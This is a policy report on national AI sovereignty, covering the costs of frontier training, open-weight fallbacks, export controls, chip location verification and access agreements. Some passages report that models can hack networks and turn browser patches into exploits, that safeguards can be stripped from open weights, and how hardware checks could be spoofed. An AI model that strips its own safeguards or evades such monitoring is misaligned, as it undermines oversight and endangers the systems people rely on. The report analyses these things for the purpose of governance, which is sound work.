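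*Sovereign by necessity* concludes that only the United States and China are on a credible path to training a frontier model, but that many countries can afford to run a capable model under national control. Its cost estimates for the cheaper options are rough orders of magnitude.

| Option | Rough cost | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train models at the frontier | Tens of billions of dollars, and rising | Dependence on foreign models | Dependence on foreign chips |
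| Run open-weight or licensed models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Sudden loss of a foreign service | Models and chips that age without replacement |
| Adapt open models to national languages | Single-digit millions per model | Neglect of local needs by the market | Dependence on someone else's base model |
| Test models and train staff | Tens of millions a year | Inability to judge or use what is available | Loss of access |
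| Control data and audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to sensitive data | Loss of access |

### Training at the frontier

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A gigawatt is more than a third of Kenya's peak electricity demand. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that a data centre Meta is building will have more than twice as much by January 2028.

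A government could start smaller, but it would struggle to keep up. The computing power that goes into frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, while a dollar buys only 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Costs should therefore grow by roughly:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5-fold a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) forecast that the largest models would cost over $1 billion to train by 2027. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If a frontier training run cost $1 billion when a government approved the data centre, and costs kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate, a run would cost about $12 billion by the time the building was finished.

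The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of it on the runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research.

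Customers pay for much of the leading companies' spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. It had $17 billion in revenue but still made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. A new state-backed developer would have to spend on a similar scale before it had any customers.

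### Training a model that is a step behind

Following the leading developers is much cheaper than competing with them. Denain and Wu report that, in twelve-month periods ending in 2025, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on computing power for research and development. By June 2026, Z.ai had the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities. Z.ai had probably raised its spending by then, and the figures exclude staff costs, but many middle-income governments could afford a budget of that size.

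Developers behind the frontier save money because they can see which methods worked for others. Some also train their models on answers from a leading developer's models. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for this purpose. A government that wanted good relations with the United States could hardly use this method.

South Korea has tried a more independent approach. A group led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch under a government programme. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took:

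6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

Training the model took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the old US threshold of 10^26. According to the CNAS index, it took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips. Renting them at $3 an hour per chip would have cost between $5 million and $8 million. If the final run takes 10% to 25% of a developer's research computing, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort would cost roughly $20 million to $80 million, plus salaries.

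About 40 per cent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks train their models from scratch, and all of these models are far behind the frontier. Some are still good enough for specific tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### Running models at home

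A country can lose access to a model even if the model runs in a data centre within its borders. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's restricted models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer. To avoid this risk, a country needs a copy of the weights on machines it controls. It can download an open-weight model or pay a developer such as the French company Mistral for the right to run a closed one.

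The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $1.9 million, so the University of Cape Town's grant could buy at most two sets of 64. A national service for ministries, hospitals and power companies would need many such sets, along with backup power, security and staff.

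Many tasks don't need a model that large. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that defenders can use weaker models to sort through security logs, review code and decide which flaws to repair first. It recommends that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model ready at home. They should also practise switching to it, since an untested fallback may fail when they need it.

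The chips still come from abroad. Nvidia supplies them for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS argues that a national data centre only shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chipmakers. This is true, but dependence on chipmakers is less dangerous, because installed chips keep working if supply is cut off.

### Adapting a model to national languages

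Developers usually build first for the languages of customers who can pay. A government can partly make up for this by further training an open model on text in local languages, which costs single-digit millions of dollars.

Of the 25 national projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, according to CNAS.

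An adapted model inherits the weaknesses of its base and becomes outdated with it. The local text remains useful for longer, because a government can reuse it with a better base model. Only 5 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026 were about data, compared with 80 per cent for infrastructure. That balance looks wrong for a country with a small budget and a language that existing models handle badly.

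### Sharing computing power

The European Union has the largest plan for sharing. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, some of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that a cluster of this size needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, it would cost $5 billion to $7 billion. If all 27 members split that cost equally, each would pay about $200 million to $250 million, which even a small member could afford.

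Five gigafactories would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. European companies also pay roughly twice as much for electricity as American ones. The gigafactories could give European researchers and companies a lot of computing power under European law, but they probably wouldn't enable them to match the leading American developers.

Africa's shared projects are far smaller. The African Compute Initiative in Cape Town aims to serve about 100 researchers in its first year and 300 by its third, at five or more institutions. If it spent its whole grant on H100s, it would have less than one chip for every two users. They could take turns adapting small models and running experiments. The proposed $60 billion African AI fund could pay for much more if governments and investors provide the money.

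The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) doesn't seem to have a comparable computing scheme, but the region does share a model. Singapore's SEA-LION covers many South-East Asian languages, and its developers publish the weights. A shared model is much cheaper than a shared cluster, and members don't have to agree on which country hosts it.

### Four national programmes

The spending figures below describe different things, so they aren't a ranking. CNAS warns that public totals mix announced plans with money governments have already spent.

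| Country | Spending | What it has built or started | What still depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon open-weight models, a government cloud and a planned 5-gigawatt campus | American chips, cloud software and export licences |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years for the main national programme | 11 projects, including language models, computing clusters and a data platform | Foreign chips and some foreign capital |
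| France | €109 billion in pledges, mostly private, and €25 million for one public machine | Public supercomputers, alongside Mistral's privately developed models | American chips and servers, and foreign investors |
| Kenya | Part of a $1 billion package that Microsoft and G42 announced in 2024 | A data-centre project that would use geothermal power | Foreign owners, platforms and hardware |

The UAE has bought the most capacity and accepted the most conditions. Oracle, an American company, operates Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. Sensitive data is supposed to stay in the emirate, but the arrangement protects the supply of computing power less well than it protects the data. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about the packages that the US government promotes abroad. Buyers decide how to set up the systems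 and which rules apply to their use, while the chips, the best models and the cloud services remain American or under American control.

India's main programme costs about as much over five years as Anthropic spends on computing power in two weeks. It concentrates on uses such as health and education, with models like Sarvam that are trained on Indian languages. India is also one of only a handful of places with working programmes for computing power, models and data. One of its supercomputers uses American chips and Emirati money, so the American and Emirati governments have some influence over its future.

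France is the only one of the four with a well-known independent model developer, Mistral, whose models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for national projects. France's public machines are much more modest. The €25 million Adastra2 has 112 AMD chips in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise system, and both companies are American.

Kenya mainly offers a site and clean electricity. The project could bring jobs and faster service for local users, but foreign companies would own the equipment. Unless the government reserves some of the capacity by contract, Kenyan universities could have to rent it at the same price as anyone else.

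### How good is the open-weight fallback?

Open weights are the only form of access that a foreign government can't withdraw. Their value depends on how far the best open model lags behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking abilities at six to seven months.

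The British and American governments measured the second gap directly when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with leading closed American models and with GLM-5.2, then the best open model for cyber tasks.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
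| ExploitBench, tasks that ended in full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, average progress through 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated company network, completed attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The network test would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network on its own if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network was built with a route through it and had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence that the model could break into a well-run bank's network.

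The gap is probably smaller for ordinary customers than in this comparison. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions refuse much of this work. A foreign security team without special access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model.

The closed models have also moved on, with OpenAI's Astra reaching a perfect, though possibly inflated, score on ExploitBench by September.

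### What could go wrong with open weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence after the assessment, according to TechInformed. Anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards with further training. This may hardly be necessary, since the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting attacks during the tests.

Attackers can use open-weight models too. In October, Epoch AI reported that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A ministry that takes weeks to install updates is an easy target for this method, whichever model it uses. Most successful attacks still rely on basic weaknesses, and *Sovereign by necessity* argues that a country with little money gets more protection from installing updates quickly, good passwords and monitoring than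 from training its own model.

The second problem is that the best open models come from China, whose government could hold back future ones. Its October draft would license open releases automatically, but Beijing could change its mind, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. A country could keep using the version it had already stored. That version would be good enough for translation for years, but it would soon be too weak to find flaws that new attack tools can exploit.

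The third is political pressure in the United States. In July 2026, reports that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models set off a dispute among American technology companies. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to base safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

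The security case for restrictions is strongest for systems that a company under a rival government's control still operates or can access remotely. In its letter, the association accepts stricter rules for such systems in government and critical infrastructure, but sees no similar reason to restrict an American company that runs published weights on its own machines. That distinction makes sense for spying but doesn't resolve concerns about safeguards, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous on an American server. Both sides also have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and computing power people need to run them.

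American restrictions couldn't remove a model from a server in Nairobi, but they could stop American cloud companies from offering it. The association's letter says most users will reach the largest open models through such companies. A Kenyan hospital that rents its computing power could then lose both its American model and its Chinese fallback because of decisions in Washington. The weights are a useful fallback only if they are in the country before a dispute starts, along with enough chips to run them.

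### Negotiating for access

Britain has already bought most of the cheaper options. It has a £2 billion plan to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, a strong testing institute and a national open-weight model on the way. British users still lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* concludes that the remaining problem for such a country is mainly diplomatic, and recommends asking for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies.

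Such promises are easy to request, but a government needs something to offer in return. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines. Malawi has nothing comparable and would do better negotiating as part of a group, for example through the African Union.

Having China as a second supplier can also help a government argue for reliable terms from the United States. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation with Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through the new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). But a government may find it hard to keep both suppliers. The UAE, for example, had to limit its cooperation with China to get American chips.

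## Could controls exclude fewer countries and still reduce the danger?

Controls could probably exclude fewer countries without becoming much weaker, but some proposals for doing this could be adopted much sooner than others. The US government could publish its criteria at any time, and chips that can show roughly where they are need only modest engineering. Chips that can prove what a large cluster is training are years away.

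The proposals also differ in whom they would help. A data-centre operator in Malaysia has needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2026. A hospital in Kenya needs no licence for those chips but may depend on a foreign model that it could suddenly lose access to.

### Notice, reasons and smaller penalties

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before its release. If someone reported an urgent danger later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to give a written decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review it.

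The response would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A repair, and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who would misuse the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer reduces the risk |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

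*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, proposes borrowing a practice from software security. Officials would tell the developer about a flaw in confidence, give it time to fix the flaw, and go further only if the fix failed. The developer would get written notice and could appeal. Before restricting a closed American model, officials would also have to show that open or foreign models don't already have the same ability.

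Under either plan, a Kenyan hospital that used a suspect model to summarise patient records would probably keep access to it while the developer blocked the dangerous requests. But only the developer would have the right to be notified and to appeal, so the hospital might still learn of a shutdown only when the model stopped working.

Neither plan deals directly with the Malaysian operator's chips, though BIS could apply the same principle by publishing its standard for the list of five countries. Rasser wants allied governments to recognise one another's model evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only later align their export controls. He would start with an existing network of ten governments that work together on testing AI, which includes Kenya and Singapore but not Malaysia.

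The usual objection is that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June 2026 shutdown was already close to capture, because it began when Amazon's chief executive privately reported a competitor's flaw to a cabinet secretary. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic, however, so its motives are less clear than his account suggests. To protect the agency, Rasser would give its leaders fixed terms, keep its findings unclassified and fund it with public money instead of industry fees.

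A better procedure would not necessarily mean more access, because an agency could publish a clear rule that still excluded Kenya. Rasser's timetable would let a temporary order stand for 30 days before officials had to explain it in writing, and the June order lasted only 18. Greater access would therefore depend on officials choosing the milder remedies. It would also depend on money, since the existing US testing centre has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

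### Judging the use instead of the components

Writing about satellites in *Dual-Use Export Classifications*, Green (2025) argues that governments should classify a product by its purpose instead of its parts. A weather satellite may carry a short-wave infrared sensor to see through cloud and smoke, and a military satellite may use the same kind of sensor to see at night. Both need the same licence application. After Hurricane María in 2017, companies could send satellite terminals to Puerto Rico quickly because it is US territory. A foreign country hit by the same storm might have to wait 40 to 90 days for a licence.

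Green would give the lightest treatment to products whose design prevents military use. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a sealed server that runs one model for reading X-rays. Lighter treatment of such a server would change little for the Kenyan hospital, which can already buy the chips, but a lot for a hospital in Kinshasa, which is under the US arms embargo. The Malaysian operator might get easier terms for a building that served only hospitals and banks.

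Narrower controls are difficult because most AI chips have no fixed use. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or, with no change to the chip itself, helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

Software can partly identify what chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their work, and recognising training is much easier than telling a civilian model from a military one. Classification by use therefore suits single-purpose products better than rented chips.

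It could also favour the same countries as before. Green notes that when the United States eased its rules for civil spacecraft in October 2024, it eased them most for Australia, Britain and Canada, and less for about forty other allies and partners. Many developing countries were in neither group.

### Metering computing power

The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* proposes a "compute quota", a limit on how much AI computing one user may consume over time. The amount is:

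compute used = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in six months, twice as many as GPT-3's training required. In two days they would perform about 7 × 10^21, roughly a ninetieth as many.

The November 2026 rule does not account for this difference because it counts only the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while one that rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first uses about 18 times as much computing. With a quota, the Malaysian operator could accept the short job and refuse the long one. The Kenyan hospital, which rents a few chips, might only have to pass an identity check.

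The institute would combine quotas with "zero trust", a computer security principle under which a system checks every request, no matter who makes it. The strictest checks would apply to sensitive models and defence work, and lighter ones to research among allies.

Cloud companies can already do basic metering because they record chip-hours to bill their customers. But a customer can split a job among several companies, which would have to pool their records across borders to catch it. Meters built into the chips would be harder to avoid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

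A quota also needs to reset at sensible intervals. If a hospital ran a server with eight H100s for five years at the same efficiency, it would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, nearly as many as the 100 chips did in six months. The hospital would eventually exceed a quota that never reset, but a developer could stay within a monthly quota by spreading a training run over a year.

For countries outside the main alliances, the larger problem is who would set the ceilings. The proposal is for the United States and South Korea, and it would give allied countries higher limits and let the rules depend partly on a user's nationality. A Malaysian researcher could then get less computing power than a Korean doing the same work, even though metering makes it possible to judge users by how much they consume.

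South Korea has its own reason to want a lasting agreement. The institute reports that in March 2026 the US Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have required licences for nearly all AI chip exports, including those to allies. The department withdrew it on 13 March.

### Chips that show where they are

BIS has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If chips could report their location, BIS would need fewer inspectors and might refuse fewer export licenses.

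The simplest method uses the speed of light:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because networks cause delays and a smuggler can add more. To make the chip seem nearer than it is, a smuggler would need its key or some other way to answer for it.

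*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that a worldwide system would need only several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain a protected area that could hold the key.

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a proposed bill, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100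 chips. The remaining doubt is mostly about running such a system on millions of chips.

This could remove the main official reason for the Malaysian operator's licence requirement, the risk of diversion. Supporters of the bill argue in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that companies could sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would move on to China. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) opened with a similar finding, that the technology could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. But a finding in a bill creates no duty, so Congress could require the tracking and leave every licence requirement in place.

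A location check, like an inspector's count, wouldn't show who was renting the chips, so an H100 in Johor would pass the check even if a Beijing company were renting it.

The bill may not result in the speed-of-light test. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can bring missing chips back for the day or remove incriminating ones. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft did not specify what would happen if someone faked the location signal.

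### Who could switch the chips off?

Chips that report their location to an American company or agency are hard to sell to foreign governments. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any such functions. CSIS warns that badly designed requirements could damage the trust that American chip sales depend on.

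The worry becomes much more serious if the chip can also be disabled. One proposal, region locking, would switch off some of a chip's functions when its location could not be verified. A hospital in Nairobi with a broken internet connection might then lose the use of a server it had paid for. Region locking would remove the main protection that owning chips gives against being cut off. According to CSIS, the draft it examined postponed the more invasive measures, such as slowing chips remotely, until after a feasibility study.

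More ambitious designs would let an operator prove how a chip had been used. A second processor in a sealed case would monitor the AI chip and record, for example, how much training it had done. The Malaysian operator could then show BIS that no customer had exceeded a limit, without revealing anyone's code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as still needing research. Existing protected areas are better suited to checking a single chip, but frontier training uses many thousands.

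*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers how rival governments might come to trust such a device. Two blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Kenya would not have to trust either bloc, only that they weren't working together. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

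1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes using this kind of hardware while leaving model weights free to download, with an international body overseeing the safeguards. This version may be the most attractive to the Kenyan hospital, which could keep using open models. The proposal would not address the millions of chips already in use, which have no such device.

### Access in return for safeguards

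In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, a policy called Atoms for Peace. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the idea to AI. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

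*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a country might receive: resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, or money. The Malaysian operator would want resources, perhaps a guaranteed supply of chips for as long as Malaysia allowed inspections. The Kenyan hospital would gain more from subsidised use of a good model, with a promise that nobody would withdraw it without cause.

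Cost is not the main obstacle. A thousandth of the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 17,000 H100 chips, more than 120 times what the University of Cape Town's grant could buy. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $510 million, not including buildings and electricity. The largest American technology companies together spend that much on computing clusters about every seven hours.

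The leading countries have less obvious reasons to agree. In the nuclear bargain, other countries promised not to build bombs, but Kenya has no frontier AI programme to give up. Malaysia has more to offer, because the United States needs its help against smuggling. A scheme based purely on exchange would therefore do most for countries that already have something to trade. Poorer countries would depend on generosity, or on the United States and China competing for their support.

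Sharing can also spread the danger. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied a research reactor to a university in Kinshasa, where it started running in 1959. Two fuel rods disappeared in the 1970s, and Italian police recovered one of them from criminals in 1998. Access to a hosted model is safer to share because the supplier can end it as soon as something goes wrong, but this also means the hospital cannot be sure of keeping it.

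### What have governments agreed to?

Governments have made or prepared several binding rules that restrict access to AI, but their promises to widen it are almost all voluntary.

The new rules that are furthest along are in the American defence bill, whose text was released on 8 December 2026. The bill would require companies to track their chips and give Congress power over exports of advanced ones, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which the November rule did not. The House had not yet voted on the bill, and none of its reported chip measures would make sales easier to a country that accepts tracking.

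Other bills come closer to Rasser's agency, though none is law. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By early December, Congress had three major proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

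The closest thing to a binding commitment on access is a set of World Trade Organization rules much older than AI. They generally forbid members from restricting exports through quotas or licences, but exempt measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the organisation could not review national security questions, and the case seems to have gone no further.

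The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 dealt with access most directly. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The accompanying charter on spreading AI more widely was explicitly voluntary, so a Kenyan hospital could not rely on the charter if a supplier cut off its access.

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, gives every member a place to raise such complaints. But it can't order anyone to grant a licence, and its mandate excludes military uses, which makes it an awkward place to settle a dispute over dual-use goods.

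Britain hopes to get further through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The published aims do not guarantee access to chips or models, but common safety checks could give suppliers one less reason to refuse access.

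G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members and could ask for access in return for accepting the checks. Kenya is represented only through the African Union, and Malaysia is not a member.
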